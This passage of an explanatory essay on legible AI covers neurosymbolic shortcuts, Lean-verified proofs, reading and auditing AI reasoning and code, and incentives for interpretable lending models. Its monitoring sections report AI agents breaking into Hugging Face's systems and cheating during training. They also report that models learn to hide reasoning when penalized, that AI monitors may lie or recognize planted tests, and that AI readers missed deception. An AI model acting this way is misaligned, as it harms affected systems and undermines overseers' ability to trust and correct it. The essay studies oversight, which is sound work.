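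Engineers could formally prove that a self-driving car always stops when the symbol "pedestrian" is true, but that proof wouldn't establish whether the symbol is true when a person is in the road.

### Giving the symbols the right meanings

More examples of the same four sums won't help, because the shortcuts already fit them perfectly, but examples of a different sum can help. Including 0 + 2 = 2 in the training data forces the network to read 2 correctly, and the other equations then determine 3 and 4. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes experiments that add such sums one at a time. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) notes that the task has no shortcuts when the data includes every pair of digits from 0 to 9. If the same network reads each picture separately,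 this is because adding a digit d to itself gives 2r(d) = 2d, so the network's reading r(d) must equal d.

Few real tasks come with such a complete set of examples. If a digit system were trained only on whether each total was odd or even, it could read every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1 and still answer correctly. According to *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025), the problem gets harder when the system has to learn the rules as well as the concepts, because wrong rules can then compensate for wrong concepts.

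*Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) examines two other remedies and their limits. One is to make a second network redraw each picture from its symbol. This would expose Shortcut A, which reads both 2 and 4 as 3, because the second network couldn't redraw both digits correctly from the same symbol. Redrawing wouldn't expose a consistent swap, such as reading every pedestrian as a red light and vice versa. The other remedy, labeling some of the concepts directly, is more dependable but requires paying people to do it.

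Developers can also try to find out which symbols to distrust by training several networks that all get the sums right but favor different readings. The networks would agree on 0 and 1 but disagree on 2, 3 and 4, so the system could mark its readings of 2, 3 and 4 as uncertain. Marconato and colleagues conclude that preventing shortcuts without a lot of labeling is still an open problem.

People can easily detect a shortcut when they can see what a symbol should mean. Testing the system on twenty labeled pictures of each digit would reveal shortcut A in minutes. Shortcuts are much harder to detect for a concept like "financially stable", which two loan officers might apply differently to the same person. MYCIN's rule traces largely avoided this problem because physicians entered the facts themselves, in words they already used.

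### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics is a fairer test of whether symbolic reasoning brings understanding, because there are no images for a system to misread. Many mathematicians now use Lean, a programming language for proofs. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks that each step follows from what came before.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which solved three problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, searches for Lean proofs with a network that suggests steps. To prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n, for example, a system like this might proceed as follows:

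1. The network suggests rewriting n² + n as n(n + 1). Lean confirms that the two are equal.
2. The network suggests using the fact that one of any two consecutive whole numbers is even. Lean confirms that this completes the proof.

If the network had suggested that n is always even, Lean would have rejected the step. The proof is easy to check and explains the result, but it doesn't explain how the network found the proof. Scientific American reports that DeepMind took more than a year to publish AlphaProof's methods in a peer-reviewed journal.

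Other proofs are certain but explain almost nothing. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek studied whether someone could color every whole number red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple, such as 3, 4 and 5 (3² + 4² = 5²), is all one color. If x₃ means "3 is red", that triple gives two conditions:

x₃ or x₄ or x₅

not x₃ or not x₄ or not x₅

Their software, which didn't use a neural network, found a coloring for the numbers up to 7,824 and proved that none exists for the numbers up to 7,825. The proof takes up about 200 terabytes. A person reading 1,500 characters a minute, day and night, would need about 250,000 years to finish it. Each step is simple, and a computer has checked them all. But the steps only rule out one group of colorings after another, so they give little idea of why coloring becomes impossible at 7,825.

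OpenAI's November 2026 result on the Fourier transform is easier to learn from. The transform splits a signal such as a sound into its frequencies, and the usual method takes about N log N operations for N samples. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, explains that the minimum in a standard theoretical model is about N√(log N). For a million samples, log N is roughly 20 and its square root roughly 4.5, so the saving is at most a factor of four or five, before practical overheads.

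A Lean proof covers the main result. Within a day of its release, a blogger rebuilt it on an Apple computer in about four hours. When the blogger compared the proof with a false statement that used an exponent of 1/3 instead of 1/2, the software rejected the match.

OpenAI also released a 41-page paper containing ideas that Maier could describe in a few paragraphs. One idea is to use a polynomial that predicts almost every output exactly, then correct the few positions where it fails. The Lean proof makes the result certain, but a reader who wants to know why it is true would start with the paper.

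### What the checker leaves to people

Lean can check a proof of the wrong statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for whole numbers when n is at least 3. Lean accepts this as a meaningful statement, but it is false because Lean's whole numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove that version, but a mistake that made the statement too weak could leave something much easier to prove than the intended theorem.

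Some formal statements depend on many definitions. Software from the company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof filled thousands of pages. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the formal statement means, and the Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. Of 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did.

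This resembles the problem with the digits. The adder guarantees that 3 + 3 = 6, and Lean guarantees that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but neither guarantees that the symbols mean what a reader thinks. However, an expert can settle the meaning of a mathematical definition by reading it, whereas the meaning of "pedestrian" in a network is spread across its weights, and people can only test it on examples.

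The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, shows how little of a formal proof people may have to read to verify it. Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, released the proof on November 20, 2026, as 17 million lines of Lean code. Experts had already vetted a statement of the hypothesis in Lean's main library. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that volunteers confirmed the code proved exactly that statement and ran the proof through several independent checkers. They certified it within about a day.

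### Knowing that a result is true and knowing why

Two months earlier, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, had objected to AI companies treating famous problems as benchmarks. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), they wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal, conceptual understanding. Mathematicians who solved famous problems had usually found new ideas, which others then simplified enough to teach to students. The medallists feared that AI could produce true statements faster than people could do this work.

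Formally verifying a proof now takes less work. Armstrong (2026), in *Autoformalization is now very easy*, reports turning a 145-page paper into 270,000 lines of Lean in about 36 hours. He had co-written the paper, so he already understood the argument. The Riemann proof, by contrast, was certified before most of it had been explained.

Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagreed with the medallists in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). Nguyen argued that mathematicians routinely use theorems they don't fully understand, so they can build on machine-checked proofs too, and called understanding "in some sense, a luxury". Gowers didn't sign the declaration either, partly because some mathematicians care most about solving problems and see understanding as a means of doing so.

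Nguyen's argument is strongest when someone can state exactly what they need. A hospital could rely on a proof that an insulin pump's software never exceeds a set dose, even if nobody could follow the proof, as long as the limit was right and the pump's sensors worked. The argument is weaker when people don't yet know what to ask. A proof about the dose wouldn't tell a doctor what to do with a patient for whom the limit was too high, but understanding why the limit was there might.

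### Making proofs readable

AI can also help people understand a formal proof, and the Riemann proof is an unusually hard test of this. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a guide to that proof, written with the help of three AI systems. The first version appeared a day after Alpöge's announcement, and by the next day it had grown to 265 pages. The guide shows how the hypothesis follows from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen assumptions. It doesn't prove any of the thirteen outright, although the full Lean proof has no such gaps.

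On November 25 Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, released a version of the Lean proof with about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. They also made a readable edition about four times as long as the compact one. A week later, Holtz's *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (2026) gave a short derivation that leaves one arithmetic bound unproved. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated map with links to the Lean code, also places the main difficulty in the arithmetic. So within two weeks people had readable accounts of how the hypothesis follows from a hard estimate, but these accounts did not prove the estimate.

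Better writing would help with many other results. A post by theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a complaint that most of OpenAI's papers were hard to read even for experts, and that Claude had written a better version of one when asked. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and says OpenAI has asked outside experts to organize groups to study them.

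An AI-written account of a proof can be wrong, like any after-the-fact explanation. But mathematicians can check whether each step follows, or formalize the account and let Lean check it. Nobody can check a description of a network's activations this way. Filippo Nuccio, who helps maintain Lean's main library, argues in *Formalisation as a concrete manifestation of mathematical understanding* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that people come to understand mathematics better by formalizing it. Mathematicians may lose that benefit if they leave the formalizing to AI and don't read the code it writes.

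Even a perfectly clear proof explains only the theorem. Someone who followed every line of the Riemann proof would know why the hypothesis is true, but not how Claude found the argument or what Claude would do on a different task.

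## Whether anyone reads what legible systems produce

Software could check every step of the Riemann proof, so nobody had to read all 17 million lines. No program can check an AI agent's written reasoning in the same way, so the reasoning helps only if someone reads it, and agents write far too much for people to read in full.

### How much a person can read

A model that writes 100 tokens a second produces about 4,500 words a minute, based on OpenAI's estimate that 100 tokens of English are about 75 words. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies and found that adults read English non-fiction silently at an average of 238 words a minute. At that rate, it would take about 19 people reading without a break to keep up with the model.

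Reading a random sample is cheaper, but it works badly for rare faults. If a share p of records contain a fault, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of n records is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To have a 95% chance of finding a fault that occurs in a fraction p of records, someone must read about 3/p records. That is 300 records for a fault that occurs once in 100, but 300,000 for one that occurs once in 100,000. Reading that many records, at 500 words each, would take one person about five years of full-time work. These figures are correct only if readers recognize the fault whenever they see it. If they recognize it half the time, they need to read twice as many records.

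The bank's points table avoids this problem because a person who has read its twelve entries knows the rule behind every future decision. Written reasoning and messages between agents are new each time, so people have to keep reading them for as long as the system runs.

### What people miss

People often don't read things that affect them. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) had 543 people join a made-up social network called NameDrop. Participants spent an average of 51 seconds on terms of service that should have taken 15 to 17 minutes to read. About 98% missed clauses that let NameDrop share their data with the National Security Agency and their employers, and take their first-born child as payment. They had little to gain from reading, since users can't negotiate such terms. Paid reviewers have more reason to read, though they may be just as short of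 time.

Even people who do look may not notice a fault. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Some saw the model's formula, which had either two or eight inputs, and others saw only its predictions. People who saw the two-input formula were better at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw no formula, although following them more closely would have made their own estimates more accurate.

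The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, however few bedrooms there were, so it badly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who saw the formula could have worked this out, yet they corrected the price less than people who didn't see it. The researchers suspected that the extra detail had distracted them from the odd layout. When the researchers added a note saying that the apartment was unusual, the difference almost disappeared. People who saw the formula also did better in an experiment where they estimated each price before seeing the model.

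The participants were online workers rather than property experts. Con Edison's engineers, who knew the power grid well, did find mistakes by reading Rudin's simple models. Readability seems to help most when readers know the subject and have some idea where to look.

### Who reviews AI-written code

Program code is a good test of whether people read what AI writes. It is legible by design, since the computer runs the same instructions that the reviewer reads, and programmers were already reviewing each other's work. A programmer or an AI agent submits a change as a pull request, which others can review before the project merges it.

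Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had submitted on the code-hosting site GitHub. About 61% received no review, and people took part in reviewing only 16%. But the results depended heavily on the project. In projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, the two kinds received similar amounts of review:

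| Who reviewed the pull request | Written by an agent | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Only AI | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| People and AI | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| Only people | 5.7% | 16.5% |

People took part in reviewing about 30% of all pull requests in the first column and 31% in the second, including unreviewed ones in the totals. They may have read more than that, because someone can read a change without commenting. On agents' pull requests, 26% of people's comments gave instructions to an AI agent, compared with 2% on pull requests that people had written.

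Researchers disagree about whether unreviewed code is becoming more common. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, looked only at changes that projects had merged. The share of agents' changes with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, the same as for people's changes. But Osmani, in *Agentic Code Review*, cites data from March 2026 that show a 31.3% rise in pull requests merged without review. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a reasonable change in method can reverse such findings. For 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had set the agent to work. If that developer counts as an independent reviewer, agents' code gets more independent review than people's code; otherwise it gets less.

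Reviewers may also become less careful with practice. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents during 2025. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, their approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4% and their comments per review fell by 22%. Approval rates for human-written code fell over the same period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. But the agents may have improved, which would justify more approvals and fewer comments, and the study had no direct measure of code quality.

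Other evidence suggests that people give AI-written code extra attention. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code. In an eye-tracking experiment reported in *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues gave 32 software practitioners human-written code, some of it labeled as AI-generated. The participants looked at the labeled code for longer, by up to 60% when it was complex, but their eye movements showed no sign of a more thorough inspection. Outside a laboratory, people may not look at AI-generated code at all. In a survey by Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, 96% of developers said they didn't fully trust such code to work correctly, but only 48% said they always checked it before committing it.

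These studies omit the most important measurement, the number of faults the reviewers caught. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in their code but chose not to count how many of those faults people found. Pull request records can show that someone approved a change, but not whether that person understood it.

### Records that no monitor was reading

Before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, they had written out much of their reasoning. OpenAI had mostly used its reasoning monitors on employees' coding work, and wasn't running them on the tests in which the incident began. The monitoring therefore didn't fail, as Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable*. In its technical report, OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, though this estimate was made with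 hindsight and may be optimistic. Investigators later read about 1,300 records of the models' reasoning, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

### Getting by with less reading

A filter can make sampling much more efficient. If simple software flags 1% of records, and those contain 80% of the faults, then a fault that occurs once in 100,000 records occurs once in 1,250 flagged ones. Reading about 3,700 flagged records would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. But nobody will read the records that contain the other 20% of faults.

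An organization can also store its records and read them only after something goes wrong. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reviewed the reasoning and actions from millions of past runs and found that cheating had become more common during the training that contributed to the incident. This finding can help prevent another incident, but it came too late for Hugging Face. The approach also depends on someone noticing the harm. A bank that wrongly refuses good borrowers may never find out, because those borrowers don't get the chance to repay.

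The possibility of an audit can influence people even if auditors read very little. If a lender could make $1 million by breaking a rule, and auditors would catch it 5% of the time, a fine of more than $20 million would make the violation unprofitable on average. This argument works better for companies than for models, which don't pay fines. Developers could instead train a model to avoid whatever auditors find. But if they penalize its written reasoning, the model may learn to leave things out of that reasoning, as happened in Google's accident.

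Summaries save the most time. If a summary is 5% as long as the original, one person can keep up with a model that writes 4,500 words a minute. But that person can't tell what the summary left out. An AI would usually have to write the summary, so the summary's value depends on how well AI can read the records.

### How well AI reads

OpenAI now relies mainly on AI readers. It aims to have them monitor every task in which a model can use tools, and to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. Staff would then read what the AI flagged. For the most severe alerts, they should pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

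METR's investigation shows both why people need AI readers and how unreliable they can be. Many of the 1,300 records were millions of tokens long. If all the records averaged two million tokens, one person would need about 68 years of full-time work to read them. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. METR concluded that it couldn't have done a similar investigation in that time without AI.

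The AI readers made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of records. They often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and in one case didn't make clear that the agent's behavior was plainly deceptive. They also wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, which often didn't highlight the most important findings. METR thinks a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents involved in the incident. METR didn't catch it lying in its analysis, but couldn't rule out that it had lied.

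AI reviewers of code have had mixed results too. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) reports that projects merged 45% of the agent-written pull requests reviewed only by AI, compared with 68% of those reviewed only by people. People may have chosen to review the more promising ones, so the gap doesn't show that AI review made the outcome worse. But the researchers also examined 98 closed, AI-reviewed pull requests, and in 60% of them, no more than 30% of the AI's comments were useful.

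### What people learn from an AI reader

A person can judge whether an AI reader's concern is justified if the AI quotes the suspicious passage. If it just reports that a record is unsafe, the person has only another model's judgment, which may be wrong in ways they can't see. People's understanding can also decline even when AI catches the faults. Programmers have traditionally used code review to learn how their colleagues' parts of a program work. Agarwal and colleagues analyzed writing by practitioners, some of whom worry that their teams are losing that knowledge, but the study didn't measure whether this was happening.

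An AI reader doesn't have to be legible if people can check the alarms it raises. A reader that reports nothing is harder to judge, but an operator can test it by planting known faults in the records. By the same arithmetic as before, if it catches all 300 planted faults, the operator can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 1% of faults like those. But real faults may be subtler than the planted ones, and a capable reader might recognize the test.

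Making the reader write out its own reasoning would help only if someone read that reasoning. A more practical approach is to handle part of the job with a short list of rules that people can read once, such as always alerting staff when an agent uses a password nobody gave it. For everything else, the operator can use readers from different developers, because they are less likely to miss the same things.

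### When unread records are still useful

Records that nobody reads routinely are still worth keeping if people will notice any harm the system causes and can undo or limit it. Investigators can then use the records as they would an aircraft's flight recorder, to find out what happened, provided the records are faithful and the operator hasn't deleted them.

These records can also be useful to the people they describe. A bank that makes a million decisions a year can't have its staff read every record, but each applicant can read their own, and a refused applicant has a good reason to. The applicant also knows whether a payment recorded as late really was late, which the bank's reviewer may not. This works only if the bank gives applicants their records and lets them challenge what the records say.

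Unread records do little good when the harm is sudden and permanent, or when it is spread so thinly that nobody notices. They can make matters worse if a regulator or manager assumes that someone is reading them and relaxes other checks.

### Measuring what people read

Operators could report what share of their records people opened, how long they spent on each, and how often reading one changed a decision. Software could collect most of this automatically. Operators could also record whether a reviewer, an AI reader or a complaint first revealed each serious fault.

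To test whether reading helps, a company could plant faults in its AI systems' work and randomly assign each case to a reviewer who sees only the result or to one who also sees a readable record of how the system reached it. About 360 cases in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of faults caught from 60% to 70%. A third group could receive an AI-written summary instead of the record. Reviewers should also predict what the system would do in new cases, since they might catch more faults without understanding the system any better. If the record improved neither fault detection nor prediction, the reason to produce it would be its use in investigations and appeals rather than routine oversight.

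## Whether markets would sustain legible AI without mandates

Readable records often do the most good for people who don't pay for them. A bank will pay to keep its points table because the table helps it find faults faster, defend itself more cheaply in court and finish audits sooner. It has much less reason to pay so that refused applicants can challenge mistakes or a regulator can spot a problem early.

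Suppose the bank makes 50,000 loans a year, earns $800 on each one that a borrower repays and loses $5,000 on each default. Replacing the table with a network would cut the default rate from 5% to 4.6%, or 200 fewer defaults. Swapping a default for a repaid loan is worth $5,800, so the table's competitiveness cost, what the bank gives up by using it, is $1.16 million a year. The bank keeps the table if

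S > C

where S is what the table saves the bank and C is the competitiveness cost. The table is worth keeping for society as a whole if

S + E > C

where E is the net benefit to everyone else, after subtracting the losses of good borrowers whom the table turns away. If S is $400,000 and E is $1 million, the table is worth keeping, but the bank will drop it.

### Two lenders

Competition can lead companies to drop legibility even when they would all rather keep it. Suppose two lenders use points tables and each makes $10 million a year. A lender that switches to a network while its rival doesn't will take $4 million of profit from the rival. But each network makes mistakes that nobody can trace, and the resulting scandals scare off customers, which costs both lenders $1 million each per network. One lender's yearly profit is then:

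| | Rival keeps its table | Rival uses a network |
|---|---|---|
| Lender keeps its table | $10 million | 10 − 4 − 1 = $5 million |
| Lender uses a network | 10 + 4 − 1 = $13 million | 10 − 1 − 1 = $8 million |

Switching adds $3 million whatever the rival does, so both switch. Each then makes $8 million instead of the $10 million it would have made if neither had switched.

Liability can change this. Suppose each network does $10 million of harm to borrowers it wrongly refuses, and courts make the lender pay for a share of it. Switching stops being profitable once that share exceeds 30%. If borrowers recover 40% of the harm, a lender that switches alone makes $9 million instead of $10 million, so both keep their tables. If they recover only 20%, both still switch. The effect of liability therefore depends on whether harmed borrowers can prove their case, which is harder when nobody can say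 why the network refused them.

A rule requiring both lenders to keep their tables also leaves each with $10 million, and nobody has to prove harm afterward. The lenders might not be able to arrange this themselves, because competitors who agree to avoid a better product can break competition law. Their preference for such a rule doesn't show that the public would benefit. If the $4 million came from offering cheaper loans to reliable people whom the tables reject, the rule would deny them those loans.

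The result depends heavily on how much better the network is. If a lender that switched alone could win only $500,000 of business from its rival, it would make $9.5 million, and both would keep their tables without any law. Wherever Rudin is right that readable models are just as accurate, companies have much less reason to abandon them.

### The case that markets are enough

Companies already choose readable models when readability helps improve them. Con Edison's engineers wanted models they could criticize because the criticism led to better predictions. Without any regulator requiring it, AI developers had models reason in writing because this made the models more capable.

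Regulated buyers have a further reason to choose legible AI. Jeong (2026) argues in *Built In, Not Bolted On* that a model that can't explain its outputs can become a liability when regulators demand a rationale long after a decision. Jeong, who develops AI systems at Korea Post Financial, points out that risk teams are much smaller than engineering teams and can't review every output. A bank could therefore save effort by building constraints into the model and having the risk team check the design. The argument is plausible, but Jeong gives no figures for how much effort this would save.

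Some banks are investing in explanation instead. In *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026), two Barclays analysts discuss a way they developed to monitor AI using mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal parts. Their work shows that a large bank wants to understand its models, but a bank can do so without buying a model that is legible by design.

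Guide Labs is the clearest test of whether anyone will buy a legible model. Chowdhry (2025) reports that the company raised $9 million in seed funding. The startup investor Y Combinator, in its profile *Guide Labs*, pitches the company's work for medicine, lending and drug discovery, where experts want to know why a model gave an answer. Madsen and colleagues reject the assumption that making a model interpretable makes it less capable. If they are right, C is close to zero and even a small saving would justify buying a legible model. However, Guide Labs' Steerling-8B has so far trailed most open models of similar size.

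In June 2026 the company launched its platform, Clarity, as an invitation-only research preview. In *Introducing Clarity*, Plant and Guo (2026) ask the chatbot to describe a computer scientist, and it describes a man. After they suppress a concept called "Person-Role Nouns", the new description is gender-neutral. They conclude that users can be more confident in the chatbot's ability to support hiring, but a neutral description doesn't show that the model would rank male and female applicants equally. *Introducing Clarity* invites companies to become partners but names no customers or prices. Investors evidently expect demand for legible language models, but there is little public evidence of sales yet.

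### The case that markets are not enough

The journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril, quoted in Guillaud's *Interprétable plutôt qu'explicable* (2026), argues that nobody will pay for a short list of conditions that a person can apply in their head, whereas a black box whose results nobody understands is easy to sell.

The CORELS rules for predicting a new charge fit on a few lines of a published article, so any court could copy them without paying. A company would therefore earn nothing by testing them locally, training staff to use them or sending salespeople to recommend them. The owner of COMPAS can pay for all of that because courts can't copy its score.

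But readable models can make money. FICO sold scorecards to lenders for decades because each lender needed a scorecard suited to its own customers and an expert to update it. A large bank can also hire analysts to build its own scorecards. Kayser-Bril's point applies best to buyers such as courts and small public agencies, which tend to buy finished products and have few people who could build an alternative.

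Buyers also have trouble judging what they are buying. *Explainable AI techniques* (Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat, 2025), from the French data protection authority's laboratory, finds that methods for explaining AI lack robustness and that scientists don't agree on what makes an explanation valid. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used the example of used cars to describe what can happen when buyers can't judge quality. Suppose half the explanation tools on sale are faithful and worth $100,000 to a bank, and the other half are worthless. A bank that can't tell them apart will pay at most $50,000. If a faithful tool costs $70,000 to make, its maker will stop selling it, and only the worthless ones will remain. Legible designs reduce this problem because a buyer can change a readable part and see whether the output changes.

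### What American lenders must tell refused applicants

Credit is a useful example of what a legal duty achieves, because American lenders have had to give reasons for refusals since the 1970s under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B. The reasons must be specific. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023) quotes the standard that they must also "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the lender used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one is the number of recent credit inquiries, according to regalert.today.

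A circular from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2023) explained how this applies to AI. Lenders can't pick a reason for refusing credit from the bureau's sample checklist unless it is specific and accurate. Cooley's *CFPB Mandates Additional Specificity in Adverse Action Communications* (2023) gives "purchasing history" as an example of a reason that is too vague. The lender would have to add details such as the type of shop or the goods. If a bank's model refused someone because of where they bought groceries, the bank could not give a late payment as the reason.

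The federal government has since weakened some protections against discrimination in lending, but lenders still have to give reasons. In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022), its guidance for lenders whose algorithms were too complex for them to identify those reasons, but the withdrawal didn't change the regulation. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes that took effect on July 21, 2026, and none of them removes the duty to give reasons. One abolishes the effects test, under which a policy that looked neutral could be illegal if it disadvantaged a protected group without sufficient justification. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that two organizations sued in October to overturn the changes.

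Without the effects test, a lender has less reason to find out whether its network is using a harmless-looking input as a substitute for race. Regulators are still interested, though. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending. It adds that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is giving its examiners a framework for reviewing AI.

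Colorado is going further than federal law. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from January 1, 2027, banks there must disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show refused applicants all the data the AI used, and let them correct mistakes. The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026). An applicant who saw the data could find that the model had read a $450 debt as $4,500, even if nobody understood the model. The law may also give banks a reason to use fewer inputs, because a bank that used thousands of transactions would have to show them all.

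### Where the reasons come from

Even with a points table, a lender has to decide which reasons to state. The official commentary on Regulation B, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, accepts several methods. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants, and report the factors with the largest shortfalls. For the applicant who scored 90 in the earlier example, the comparison might look like this, with invented averages:

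| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age of accounts | 25 | 27 | 2 | 34 | 9 |
| Debt | 20 | 21 | 1 | 22 | 2 |
| Late payments | 25 | 36 | 11 | 30 | 5 |
| Accounts in good standing | 20 | 18 | −2 | 21 | 1 |
| **Total** | **90** | **102** | **12** | **107** | **17** |

The main reason is the late payment in the first comparison and the age of the accounts in the second. Both reasons are accurate because the table did award those points. Under the commentary, the lender also doesn't have to describe how a factor hurt the applicant, so the letter can leave out that one late payment lowered the score by 20 points.

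Lenders that use complex models usually calculate the reasons for a decision afterward, often with Shapley values. For the points table, this method gives exactly the shortfalls in the last column when all applicants are used as the comparison. In a neural network, Shapley values can be a poor guide to what would change the decision. The listed reasons may also account for only a small part of the decision. The online lender Upstart has used models with more than a thousand variables. If an applicant to such a lender falls 60 points short and the four largest factors account for 10 of those points, a letter listing those four leaves five-sixths of the shortfall unexplained.

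Lenders accept these difficulties because they expect better predictions. Public evidence of how much predictions improve is mixed. On the FICO contest data, a readable model did about as well as a neural network. In *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found that machine learning predicted defaults on American mortgages better than simpler statistical models, but Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely to gain from the change. The improvement in accuracy may be larger for lenders with detailed transaction histories, but those lenders rarely publish comparisons.

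### Explanation duties in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain fully automated decisions. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated assessment.

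The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, in a form an ordinary person could understand. Sending a complex formula would not be enough, but showing how different personal data would have changed the result might be. If a company objects that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see.

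A lender can meet this standard without a readable model by changing a fact, such as the applicant's debt, and rerunning its network. A bank with a points table could do the same or simply show the table.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Companies using such a system must be able to interpret its output, and people seriously affected by its decisions can ask for an explanation of its role. The main high-risk duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers have postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. As Jeong observes, the Act classifies a system by its use, so a decision tree that screens credit card applicants is in the same category as a deep network. A lender gains from choosing the tree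 only if it makes the duties cheaper to meet.

### Whether the duties produced legible models

Laws that require lenders to give reasons for their decisions have mostly produced explanations rather than legible models. Lenders were using scorecards by the late 1950s, before they had to give reasons, so the requirement didn't cause them to adopt scorecards. It may have helped scorecards last, since they made reasons easy to find. But once software could generate reasons for complex models, lenders could use those models and still comply.

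Legal duties to give reasons have had some influence on design, and can push companies toward models that are easier to explain, even if people can't read them in full. The credit bureau Equifax, for example, developed a neural network with constraints that fix the direction in which each input can move the score, so more late payments can never raise it. This makes the stated reasons more dependable, although a person still couldn't work out the score by hand.

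A regulator could make the duty stricter without banning any type of model by requiring lenders to keep every version of a model and rerun refused applications with the cited factor improved. If late payment was the main reason in 1,000 letters, but removing it barely changed most of those applicants' scores, the letters were probably wrong.

### Rudin's rule and three objections

Rudin has proposed banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. She also suggested a weaker rule that would require an organization introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same problem. Kayser-Bril likewise argues that lawmakers could require interpretable models, at least where they perform as well as black boxes.

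One objection is that a large bank can afford to search for a readable model, but a county court may not be able to. A state could pay for one search on behalf of all its courts and publish the result. This would also address Kayser-Bril's complaint, because taxpayers would fund the free list of conditions that no company has a reason to sell.

Evasion is harder to prevent. A company that wants to keep its black box could put far less work into the readable alternative than into the network, then report that the alternative performed worse. It could also choose whichever measure of accuracy favored the network. The regulator could respond by giving outside researchers the data and letting them try to match the network with a readable model. FICO's contest also gave researchers data, but it asked them to build a black box and explain it. Privacy rules would limit what the regulator could share.

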